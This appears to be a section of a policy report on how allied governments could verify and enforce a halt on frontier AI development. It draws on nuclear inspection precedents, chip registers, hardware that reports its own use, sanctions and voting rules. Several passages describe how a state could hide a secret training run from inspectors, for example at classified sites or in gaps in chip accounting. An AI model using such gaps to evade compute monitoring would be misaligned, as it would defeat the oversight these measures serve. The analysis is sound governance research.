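Whether a country cheats depends on what it expects to gain. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If its rival catches it in time, a country that cheats ends up in the open race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 – *p*), which falls below 2.5 once *p* passes about 32 per cent.

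Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the assumed cost, that buys enough monitoring to catch a continuing breach after about 18 months on average. With that much monitoring, the other side needs at least 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of catching the breach. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, and from then on enough monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it means that no agreement can start.

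Allies, however, would be watching the leader. The main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to catch a breach by the leader. In another version, that time also shrinks as compute grows, and a leader wins a decisive advantage once it has made as much progress as a normal first year would bring. The follower then has 7.0 months to react after one year and 3.9 after two, and the agreement lasts only 12.4 months.

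The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, which would be optimistic for a classified American project. A 32 per cent chance of being caught may deter cheating, but about two in three breaches would still go undetected. To catch nine in ten from the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

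### Would an ally's threat to restart mean anything?

In the model, each rival complies because the other threatens to restart its own work. Most allies could not make that threat convincingly. A country that restarts gains some influence over the technology but pays for development and makes a catastrophe more likely. With the values in *Agreements Have a Clock*, restarting beats waiting only for a country that expects more than a third of the control over advanced AI if the race resumes. France or Japan could hardly expect that much against the United States, and Estonia could expect none. Monitoring alone, however good, would then not deter Washington, and allies would need another threat, such as withholding chipmaking machines.

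As compute grows, allies have less time to react if the United States has not stopped. They could keep that time roughly constant by capping chips so that the total stock stays level, but this would reduce Taiwan's and Korea's exports.

### Why the United States might not be able to hide it

A secret American project could well leak. If 500 people worked on it and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of telling a journalist or an ally, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be over 99 per cent. If careful selection of staff cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a leak would still be 39 per cent.

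But leaks can take years. By *Der Spiegel*'s account, the targeting of Merkel's phone stayed secret for 11 years. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly kept a huge weapons programme. Western governments got their first detailed inside account of it only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. With its free press, the United States would probably be worse at keeping such a secret, but it would need to do so for only about a year.

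American politics would also make secrecy harder. A president who approved covert work would give the opposition in Congress grounds for attack, and the next president might expose the work. But politics does not always prevent secrecy. Congress paid for the wartime atomic bomb project while few members knew what it was, and Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became president.

Companies would have their own reasons to object, since they can't sell a model that officially doesn't exist and each would resent a competitor that had permission to continue. Anthropic published its disagreement with the June order on the day it arrived. Bove recounts that the company had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the department then labelled it a "supply-chain risk". But Anthropic obeyed the June order immediately, and at the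 end of the month it promised the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of compute for joint work on AI security. That work is legitimate, but an ally couldn't easily tell whether it had turned into something else.

The last argument against secret work is that an uncontrollable AI built in America would endanger Americans too. This would restrain a government that believed in the danger, but would do little to restrain officials confident that they could control their own project, which they might even call safety research.

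A secret American effort to build AI far more capable than today's models would probably come out eventually, though perhaps not within the few months allowed in Gan's model. A small team with security clearances could hide modest improvements to existing models for much longer. Allies would therefore have reason to worry even if the United States had stopped, because they would see much the same thing either way.

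### Washington's doubts about its allies

The United States has its own reasons to keep allies out. While Congress was drafting the McMahon Act, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the British side of the wartime project, for giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain had cleared and sent to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, confessed to much more serious spying. Americans who had opposed sharing with Britain could cite his case as proof that they had been right.

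In AI, the worry would be that an ally let American methods reach China. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by picking up what the leader has already discovered. If it did so half as fast, it would need 2.9 months more than the original 12 to catch up. Allies, like the United States, would rely on those extra months if China broke an agreement or never joined one.

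Every additional government with access adds people who might steal or sell what they see, though allies could answer that two of the most damaging leaks in American history came from Americans, Snowden and the navy spy John Walker. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. His own model includes only the financial cost of monitoring, not this security risk, so the United States may be willing to accept less monitoring than the model implies.

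Washington would probably trust some allies more than others, as it did in 1958 when it agreed to share nuclear weapons information with Britain. If it let British but not Emirati officials inspect its classified computing facilities, it would lower the risk of theft, but Abu Dhabi would have to take Britain's word that American frontier AI development had stopped.

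## How could allies inspect one another?

Allies could inspect one another through a joint body that visits data centres, counts chips and interviews staff, with outsiders rechecking some of its work. Governments have run similar inspectorates for nuclear material for more than sixty years, so there is good evidence about how such institutions work. There is less evidence about inspecting AI, because most of the technical checks exist only as designs, and any conclusions about a halt are inferences.

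### Why inspection would help to hold a halt together

In the earlier example of a halt that fails if anyone cheats, a member should comply only if it sees at least a 35 per cent chance that all nine of its partners will comply. If it is 80 per cent sure of each partner, that chance is only 13 per cent, so it should stop complying.

Suppose inspectors then visit all nine, using methods that would catch a cheat 60 per cent of the time, and find nothing. Each clean report raises the member's confidence in that partner from 80 to about 91 per cent, and the chance that all nine are complying rises to 42 per cent. The member should now stay in the coalition, even though no partner has changed its behaviour. Inspections might also deter some cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that good verification can bring about agreements, as it has before.

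The benefit of inspection depends on honest reporting. If reports left out half of the cheats whom inspectors caught, the chance that all nine other members were complying would be only 23 per cent, and the member should leave. False alarms would also do damage. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly accusing each of ten members, the chance of at least one false accusation in a given year would be 40 per cent.

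### Euratom and the charge of self-inspection

Six West European countries set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1958. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to undeclared uses. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission consults a government about each inspector only once, before the first visit. Inspectors may then enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with the material, as far as the checks require. A government official may accompany them but may not delay them.

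If inspectors are kept out of a plant, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can itself order the inspection and seek approval afterwards.

The Euratom Treaty exempts nuclear material from inspection if a government is processing it for defence or has stored it in a military establishment. Euratom therefore checks civil plants in France but not French weapons. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, credits Euratom's legal powers for the fact that inspectors have found no major diversion since 1958. However, Kilb worked for Euratom, and the record would look the same if inspectors had missed a diversion.

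The obvious objection was that Europe would be inspecting itself. Sterling Cole, the American who first headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fought the arrangement in the late 1950s because he thought it undermined his agency and would lead other regions to ask for the same. The dispute grew in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany and Italy. Both refused, partly because some inspectors might be Soviet citizens.

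Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, draws on his time as an American negotiator to describe the way out of the impasse. A US official suggested treating Euratom as a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA as its outside accountants, who would check the books from time to time. Euratom's members could not agree on the idea. American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva nevertheless drafted a text that allowed for it, without authority from either government, and each side told its own government that the draft was the other's.

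The final treaty let countries make their inspection agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom's members could bargain together. They held back ratification until they had terms they liked, which took seven rounds of talks between November 1971 and July 1972, according to an IAEA account.

Under the settlement in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), the IAEA checks Euratom's findings and must take its own measurements, but it has to consider how well Euratom's system works. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Euratom can require IAEA staff to read sensitive designs on Euratom's premises instead of taking copies. The Europeans may reject individual inspectors, though repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board.

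The most useful rule for a halt is one that applies to the IAEA's board. The board can act if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, without having to show that any was. Under a similar rule, inspectors who could not get into a data centre could report that fact without proving that anyone had trained a model there.

### Neighbours who inspect each other

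In 1991, Brazil and Argentina created ABACC, an agency through which each inspects the other's nuclear plants. They exchanged lists of their facilities and material that January and began trial inspections before signing the treaty in July. Members of a halt coalition could also start by exchanging lists of data centres while they negotiate their treaty.

Argentina and Brazil have equal weight in ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country appoints two of the four members of its governing commission and six of the twelve officials in its secretariat, and the top two officials swap jobs every year. Each country's nationals inspect the other's plants. In 2024 they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 visits to check the design of plants.

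The agency calls in inspectors for particular missions from a list of about 100 people in the two countries' nuclear industries. Marzo, who later headed the agency, explains in *ABACC*, a talk from the mid-1990s, that it tries to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who understands the type of plant being inspected. An AI inspection team might pair an auditor with an engineer who has run large training jobs.

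ABACC also covers military work, which Euratom does not. Brazil's navy had an enrichment plant on one of its bases, and inspectors had to be able to visit it without warning. Marzo admits that military hierarchy and secrets made this difficult, but the inspections took place. But neither country had nuclear weapons to hide, so the example is only a partial guide to inspecting the Pentagon.

ABACC's secretariat evaluates the results, and the commission tells both governments about any anomaly, according to the United Nations' *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (2025). The commission has two members from each country, so it could deadlock over a serious accusation. The IAEA reduces that risk because it also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions. It would refer a case of non-compliance to the UN Security Council, according to NTI,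 an American non-profit that works on nuclear security.

Having two inspectorates wasted effort at first. Marzo complained that five or six people sometimes turned up at a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. The agencies now coordinate their visits.

### Inspecting one ally more than the others

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and its allies recorded the promise in the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954). This helped West Germany join NATO. The Western European Union, a defence pact of Britain and six continental countries, set up an Armaments Control Agency to check that West Germany kept its promise.

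The agency made 22 inspections in West Germany in 1962, including three at missile depots and three at missile units, according to Hansard (1963). It also inspected British military depots on the continent, and CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European history, holds papers on those inspections.

Private factories were harder to enter. Surprise visits needed a legal basis, which a convention of December 1957 was supposed to provide. The convention would also compensate firms for damage from the checks, according to Hansard's *Armaments Supervision*. In June 1961 West Germany had still not ratified it (Hansard, 1961). A halt coalition that announced inspections before its members had passed the necessary laws could lose years in the same way.

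The agency also did not check the most dangerous weapons. It inspected the ally that had promised not to build an atomic bomb, but not the nuclear weapons of France, which tested its first bomb in 1960. Governments were discussing controls on members' nuclear stocks in 1961, but in December 1968 a British minister said that the agency was not carrying out any checks on atomic weapons (Hansard, 1968).

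### Peer review of money-laundering rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and reviews how well its members follow them. A small team of officials from other members reads the country's laws and spends about two weeks there interviewing officials and bankers. The team then writes a report, grading the country on 40 recommendations and on 11 tests of whether the laws work in practice. The full membership discusses and adopts the report, and one country's objection normally cannot block it. FATF then publishes the report.

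In 2016, peers gave even the strongest member, the United States, the lowest grade on four recommendations, including one on finding out who really owns a company. Congress later passed a law that made companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The published grade may have helped the law to pass, but it did not prevent the exemption.

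A review of this kind could verify part of a halt. Visiting officials could establish whether Britain had banned large training runs and whether its regulator had enough staff, but they would be unlikely to find a secret run in two weeks of interviews.

### The American offer of 1967

Countries without nuclear weapons also objected to inspection on commercial grounds. According to an IAEA account, they feared industrial espionage and a handicap in competing with the nuclear powers, which would keep their freedom of action. They insisted that the nuclear powers open their civil plants to inspection too. West Germany and Japan pressed hardest for this because both planned large nuclear industries.

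On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The American agreement took effect only in 1980. The United States has listed well over 200 plants as open to inspection, but the IAEA has chosen to inspect only a handful at a time. In recent years it has inspected just one, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

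The IAEA had good reason to choose so few American facilities. It was short of money and inspectors, and showing that a country with thousands of bombs had not diverted civil uranium would have proved little. The offer still served its political purpose, because the West German and Japanese governments could tell their industries that American firms had accepted the same rules, although those firms bore very little of the burden.

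A halt coalition could not treat its strongest member this way. The United States would have most of the chips, so the main purpose of inspections would be to check it. An offer that led to inspectors visiting only one site would not reassure the other members.

### Was South Korea treated leniently?

In August 2004, after stricter reporting rules had taken effect there in February, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. The IAEA's inquiry also covered plutonium that South Korean scientists had separated in the early 1980s. Some of the uranium reached 77 per cent enrichment, not far below the level usual in weapons, but the whole batch weighed about 0.2 grams. The plutonium weighed about 0.7 grams, and the IAEA assumes that a bomb takes around 8 kilograms of plutonium, more than 10,000 times as much.

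In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern about South Korea but did not formally find it in breach or report it to the Security Council. In September 2005 the board formally found Iran non-compliant, after Iran had concealed a far larger programme for 18 years.

The difference in scale and Seoul's cooperation after it confessed explain much of the difference in treatment. But South Korea had to declare the work whatever the amount. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections at the time, later argued that the board should have found South Korea in non-compliance. He has a point, because if the board calls something a breach only after deciding that it is serious, a country's friends get two chances to excuse it.

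An ally's breach of an AI halt would probably look at first like a modest experiment with a plausible research purpose, and the ally's government would promise to cooperate. Inspectors should therefore record every breach as a breach, however small, and members could argue separately about how to respond.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Most proposals combine six kinds of check.

| Check | What it would show | State of development |
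|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who has large numbers of AI chips, and where | Design, though makers' sales records and export licences cover part of it |
| Site visits | Whether the chips on the register are there | Could start now, but no treaty provides for them |
| Monitoring of large data centres | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Cameras and seals exist; most other methods need development |
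| Hardware that reports its use | The same, with fewer visits | Design, using some existing parts |
| Staff interviews | What researchers are working on | Established in nuclear inspection, not yet used for an AI treaty |
| Protected whistleblowers | Work that nobody declared | Exists in some domestic laws, not between allies |

A register would begin with governments' own declarations. Scher and colleagues would check these against records from chipmakers, power use, intelligence reports and tips, and then follow each new chip from the factory. Allies have an advantage here because most of the factories are in Taiwan and Korea. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments could do this immediately, given access.

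Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method is for the data centre's operator to record its work and show that the unaccounted-for chip hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the code.

Another method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips within a group would keep their fast links, so they could answer customers' questions, but the slow links between groups would make large training runs inefficient. The paper rates this method as especially promising because it needs only small changes to current technology and inspectors wouldn't have to read any code.

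Hardware that reports its own use could eventually replace many inspection visits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed "guarantee processor" fitted beside each AI chip, which would report the chip's activity in a form others could check. An international body would oversee production, with someone from each major bloc in the factory, and would test a random sample of finished devices.

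Allies would have to trust whoever designed the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, each from a different bloc, and locking the chip if their answers disagree. Europe and the United States could each supply one, so neither would have to rely on the other's engineering. In their example, this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. In *Mechanisms*, Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Nvidia already sells chips that can protect data from their own operators, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would withstand a determined government.

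Monitoring chips would reveal little about research, because a small team can do it with few chips. The coalition would have to depend on what people told inspectors. Interviews would work best if inspectors chose whom to see and could return a year later to ask what had become of a project.

Whistleblowers need legal protection before they speak. A 2025 California law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. Both deal with breaches of domestic rules, so an American engineer who reported a secret government project to a Japanese inspector could still go to prison.

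### The main objections

Companies would worry about trade secrets, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors from industry would not work here because it would put a Google engineer inside Mistral's data centre. A coalition could hire permanent inspectors and bar them from working for an AI company for several years after they leave. It could also copy the 1973 rule that lets inspectors read sensitive documents only on the owner's premises. Counting chips and checking cables reveals few secrets. Interviews are riskier because an inspector could remember a good training method, so inspectors should ask what a team is working on but not how it does the work.

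Classified sites are a harder problem. Euratom's exemption for defence material was tolerable because its members had not promised to give up all military nuclear work. A halt would forbid frontier development by anyone, so a similar exemption would leave out the sites that allies most wanted to see. ABACC's inspections of a naval base suggest a compromise, in which inspectors check the equipment and stay away from everything else. Intelligence agencies would object, correctly, that even the number of chips in a building is secret, and governments would have to decide whether the halt was worth disclosing it.

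Allies may overlook one another's breaches, as the South Korean case suggests, and may be reluctant to ask awkward questions. Since 1997, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand a short-notice inspection of any suspected site, but none ever has, probably because the demand amounts to an accusation. Random visits don't require anyone to make an accusation. An auditor from outside the coalition also helps, but would need access that allies might prefer not to give.

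Members would also be unequal in their power to inspect, since Estonia has nothing like America's intelligence agencies and could not spare ten engineers. Sending equal numbers of inspectors worked for two countries of roughly similar nuclear capability but would be clumsy for thirty. A common inspectorate on Euratom's model would give Estonia and the United States the same reports, but American officials would still enter any dispute better informed because they would also have their own intelligence.

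### A design for inspecting the United States

The scheme below combines parts of the precedents above. It was devised for this report, no government has proposed it, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

A joint inspectorate would employ its own staff, as Euratom's does, and no more than a quarter of them would be American. Washington could reject an individual inspector but would have to accept one of the next two candidates. The inspectorate would visit every other member under the same rules, so that American companies could not complain that only they were inspected.

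| American site | What inspectors would do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 20 largest data centres | Two resident inspectors count chips, watch cameras and check the limits on data links | Every day |
| 180 other declared data centres | Two inspectors do the same | Two days, six times a year, on random dates |
| Classified data centres | Two inspectors with security clearances count chips and check data links, without seeing screens or documents | Four times a year, on random dates |
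| AI laboratories | Inspectors interview staff whom they choose | Twice a year |

Fithian estimates that a training run like GPT-6 Astra's takes four to six months, so a smaller data centre would probably get two or three visits during a run. The inspections in the first two rows of the table would take about 18,900 inspector-days on site a year. ABACC pays for about 2.25 days of work for each day its inspectors spend in a plant. At that ratio, and with 220 working days a year, the coalition would need about 190 inspectors. If each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $58 million, about 0.2 per cent of the price of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

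Congress would have to write the inspectors' right of entry into law. When it did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that he thought might threaten national security. The Senate probably wouldn't pass an AI law without a similar clause. The coalition could accept the clause on one condition, borrowed from the 1973 settlement with Euratom. If the president refused a visit, inspectors would report within three days that they could not verify the site, and the report would go to every member.

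A panel of five technical specialists, at most one of them American, would decide the findings, with 30 days to classify each case as explained, unexplained or a breach. It would publish the classification but share the evidence only with governments. Washington could attach a reply but could not delay publication. The unexplained category would let the panel report a puzzling result without accusing anyone. Each year a team from countries outside the coalition, such as Switzerland and Brazil, would repeat one in twenty of the inspections at unclassified sites.

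Congress would also have to protect employees who spoke to the inspectorate. For secret work, it could name a few officials with security clearance, including at least two from different allied countries, and let staff report breaches of the halt to them without committing a crime. American agencies would resist this more than any other part of the scheme. Britain would be the ally most likely to get a place, but a second country is needed so that the other allies do not have to rely on Britain alone.

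Allies would check the register against their own records. TSMC would report how many AI processors it had made for American customers, including those from its Arizona plants. Korean firms would report their shipments of high-bandwidth memory, and Micron, an American company that also makes this memory, would have to do the same. Inspectors would compare the totals with the chips they had counted.

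The comparison would need to be precise, because a run like GPT-6 Astra's would probably take less than 2 per cent of American compute. Broken, resold and exported chips could easily leave a gap of that size in the first year, before inspectors had traced them. Allies would have to accept that uncertainty at first. It would be greatest for classified sites, because inspectors can visit only those Washington has declared.

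## What would keep members from leaving or cheating?

Suppose a member of a halt coalition would gain 2 units from a secret breach, whether or not it was caught, and lose 5 if its partners caught and punished it. Its expected gain is 2 minus 5 times the chance of punishment, which is negative once that chance exceeds 40 per cent. If the breach gained it 4 units, the chance would have to exceed 80 per cent. If the gain were above 5, even certain punishment would not deter the member.

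Doubt about the penalty makes cheating harder to deter, just as a larger gain from cheating would. If the member thinks its allies would impose the penalty only half the time, its expected loss from being caught is 2.5, and inspectors would need to catch more than 80 per cent of cheats to deter it. If they catch 60 per cent, the member must think there is at least a two-in-three chance that its allies will impose the penalty.

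These numbers would also change during a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence as a game between states, finds that states have more room to cooperate when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. In the longer run, better algorithms are likely to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Inspectors who count chips would then catch fewer cheaters. If their success rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the penalty would have to double to deter cheating equally well.

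No coalition has ever punished an ally for building AI, so the evidence on whether one would comes from research on economic sanctions and from disputes within the EU, NATO and other alliances. It suggests that a coalition could deter most of its members but would struggle to deter the United States.

### What the coalition could take away

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force against its facilities. The draft has no fines, and ordinary members have no votes to lose, but an allied coalition could choose from a wider range of penalties.

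| Measure | Where it would hurt most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of votes | Members with a real say over the rules | Friends may protect the offender |
| Fines | Members that receive money from the coalition | Governments hesitate to fine a large partner |
| Fewer new chips | The Gulf states, Britain, most of Europe | Chips already installed keep working |
| No access to approved models | Members without strong models of their own | American companies own most of the models |
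| Shared benefits that end on exit | Members receiving compensation for lost chip sales | Deters no more than the payments are worth |
| Long notice before exit | Members with few secret sites | A government can use the time to prepare |

The EU can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates its basic values, but only if all the other national leaders agree that the member has done so. The EU opened this procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other, and years later neither had lost its vote.

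Fines worked better when the EU already held the money. In 2021 its Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring a ruling about its judges. Poland refused, so the European Commission deducted the fines from EU funds due to Poland. But finance ministers avoided punishing one another's governments for large budget deficits. In 2003 they declined to move towards penalising France and Germany, and in 2016 the EU cancelled fines for Spain and Portugal. A halt coalition could therefore collect a deposit from every member at the start, or deduct fines from the compensation it paid for lost sales.

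A threat to cut off access can be credible even between military allies. In July 2019 Turkey, a NATO member, began receiving a Russian air-defence system. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme within days, and in December 2020 imposed sanctions on its defence procurement agency. Washington could bear the consequences because Turkey stayed in NATO and American forces stayed at their base there. But Turkey still had the Russian missiles five years later, so the penalty may have done more to warn other buyers than to change Turkish policy.

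The United States could withhold chips and models from the UAE or France in much the same way. The threat would be weaker against Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips. Allies could not withhold American models from the United States.

A member could also avoid penalties at home by moving its researchers to a country outside the halt. MIRI would prohibit members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting or teaching banned research anywhere. It would also have members ban imports of AI services from non-members, so a country that left would lose customers as well as chips.

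### Do sanctions work between friends?

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Daniel Drezner (1999) argued that sanctions extract more from allies than from adversaries, but that governments use them more readily against adversaries. He attributed both patterns to whether the two sides expect further conflict. A government that expects another quarrel holds out because it fears that any concession will strengthen its opponent and invite new demands. An ally has less to fear and concedes more, but the country considering sanctions is also less willing to harm itself to hurt an ally.

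An American dispute with South Korea fits the pattern. In 1975 South Korea, which was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb, arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. American officials threatened to hold back loans for a nuclear power station and said the whole relationship, including military ties, was at stake. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. South Korean scientists still separated plutonium in the early 1980s, so the threat did not end all such work.

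Drezner tested his theory on a collection of sanctions cases since 1914, compiled by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, and on Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. The political scientist Robert Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 cases that Hufbauer's team had counted as successes and accepted only five. Lists of sanctions also tend to omit threats that worked without being carried out, which are probably common between allies. The general pattern is plausible, though allies did not give in during the Siberian pipeline dispute, and the evidence does not support a numerical estimate of how likely they are to do so.

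In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin studied when countries join sanctions that another country wants. In 99 cases since 1945, cooperation was greater when an international organisation had called for the sanctions and when the leading country bore substantial costs itself. Both make it harder for the leader to back out and leave its partners exposed.

One of Martin's cases is the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain persuaded the other members of the European Community to ban imports from Argentina. Those members were negotiating with Britain over budgets and farm prices at the time, so they had other reasons to keep its goodwill. Italy and Ireland dropped out after a month, but the rest of the Community kept the ban.

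After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, CoCom members stopped granting exceptions for sales to the Soviets. The United States, which had requested the most exceptions, gave up a lot.

Martin's statistics may exaggerate what organisations achieve, because an organisation is more likely to call for sanctions that its members already support. Her cases also concern punishing outsiders, which is easier than punishing a member that takes part in the decision. Even so, her findings suggest that allies would find an American promise to halt more believable if Washington closed its own largest projects first and gave a joint body the power to judge its compliance.

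### Who decides that a member has cheated?

A unanimity rule reassures governments that nobody can impose a decision on them, but it makes punishment unlikely. Suppose one of ten members cheats, and each of the other nine is 90 per cent likely to vote for the penalty. If they decide independently, there is only about a 39 per cent chance that all nine agree. The penalty of 5 in the opening example then averages only 1.9, less than the gain of 2, so it would not deter the member even if inspectors caught every cheat.

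With **majority voting**, those nine would almost certainly approve the penalty. A majority can decide quickly but cannot always make outvoted members comply. In September 2015, EU ministers outvoted Hungary and three other countries to share out 120,000 asylum seekers. Hungary sued, lost and still took none of them. A government asked to close its leading AI company would have far more reason to resist.

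**Control by one or two great powers** can be the fastest arrangement. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change lasts 30 days unless the United States and China approve it for longer. But either country could veto a finding against itself or a friendly state. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting any member take protective action on its own. The prospect of such action might worry Beijing or Washington, but a small member such as Estonia could hardly threaten either. In an allied halt led by Washington alone, American officials would judge American laboratories.

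The World Trade Organization (WTO) combines speed with some protection against bias in how it adopts rulings. Under the older trade rules, the losing country could block a ruling. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A halt coalition could use the same rule for penalties and require unanimity to raise the ceiling on training, which would make it easier to punish a breach and harder to weaken the halt.

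The WTO's later history shows the limit of such rules, because a powerful member can disable a court even if it can't veto its rulings. The United States disliked some rulings and blocked the appointment of new appeal judges. By December 2019 too few remained to hear cases, so a country that lost could avoid a final ruling by appealing.

### Could middle powers form their own coalition?

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, have proposed a halt that would not need American leadership. They designed it for middle powers, countries with some economic or military weight but no prospect of winning an AI race. Members would accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to everyone else, and refuse outsiders' AI services. They would agree in advance which AI activities to penalise and how, from tighter export controls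 up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. Because all members would act together, no single country would face all of any retaliation.

The agreement would start once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, and eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

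The population requirement is the harder one to meet. The EU and Britain together produce about a fifth of the world's output but have only about 6 per cent of its people. Adding Japan and South Korea would raise the population share to roughly 8 or 9 per cent, but adding only India would meet the requirement. India could therefore demand major concessions for joining, and Washington could offer it incentives to stay out. India has already signed Washington's San Francisco Declaration.

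A commenter on the proposal argued that the United States could press members one at a time and make early defection attractive. Alex Amadori, who co-wrote the proposal, called this a good point that the first version had not addressed. He suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. He also thought that governments would hold firm only if they believed in the danger, including that of living permanently under an American or Chinese superpower.

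Heavy penalties would help only up to a point. Suppose American tariffs cost a member 3 and the coalition would charge it 5 for leaving, so it stays. If Washington also offers a trade deal worth 3, the member gains 6 by leaving, which is more than the penalty, and it goes. Washington has to make that offer only to a few important members, while the coalition needs a penalty large enough to hold all of them. A heavier penalty would also make undecided governments less willing to join. Amadori's point about belief is the better answer, because a government that thinks the alternative is subjugation won't be easily persuaded to leave by a trade deal.

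In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht praises the proposal's honesty about what stopping a superpower would take, but calls it an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". He doubts that overstretched governments would use their influence on a global mission. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be economic suicide. Dependence adds to the economic risk. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will add to their problems.

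PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should admit AI products to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Members would give up much less than in a halt, so they would have less reason to cheat, but companies could keep building more powerful models. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against trying to build frontier AI and suggests that they keep their influence through factories, chips and, where they have them, nuclear weapons. That might protect them during an AI race, but it would not stop the race.

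### If the United States left

A leader could leave the coalition after coming to doubt the danger, even if no member had cheated. MIRI says that coalitions last only as long as the threat they face, and the longest-lived of the seven it lists held together for ten years. Two of the seven lost a major member to a separate peace, when Venice left the Holy League against the Ottoman Empire in 1573 and when Russia left the First World War in 1918. A halt of twenty years would have to survive about five American presidential elections. If each election had a 10 per cent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the chance of an American exit would be 41 per cent.

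A notice period would give allies some warning, but perhaps not much protection. On 1 February 2019, the United States announced that it was leaving a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. The treaty required six months' notice, but Washington suspended its obligations the next day. It left on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile that the treaty had banned. A laboratory could spend a notice period collecting data and preparing its chips, then start training on the day the halt ended.

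Nobody could force the United States to hand over its chips on leaving, as MIRI's draft requires. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that members could install beforehand:

- switches that let one country permanently disable another's chips
- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences
- data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement

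Forethought mentions a similar idea, placing American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. For an allied halt, licences look the most practical of these options. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could each have a vote on renewals, which would give them leverage over the United States that they otherwise lack. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic alarmed Europeans, and Americans would probably not accept foreign power to shut off their own chips. American engineers might also be able to remove the locks that enforce the licences.

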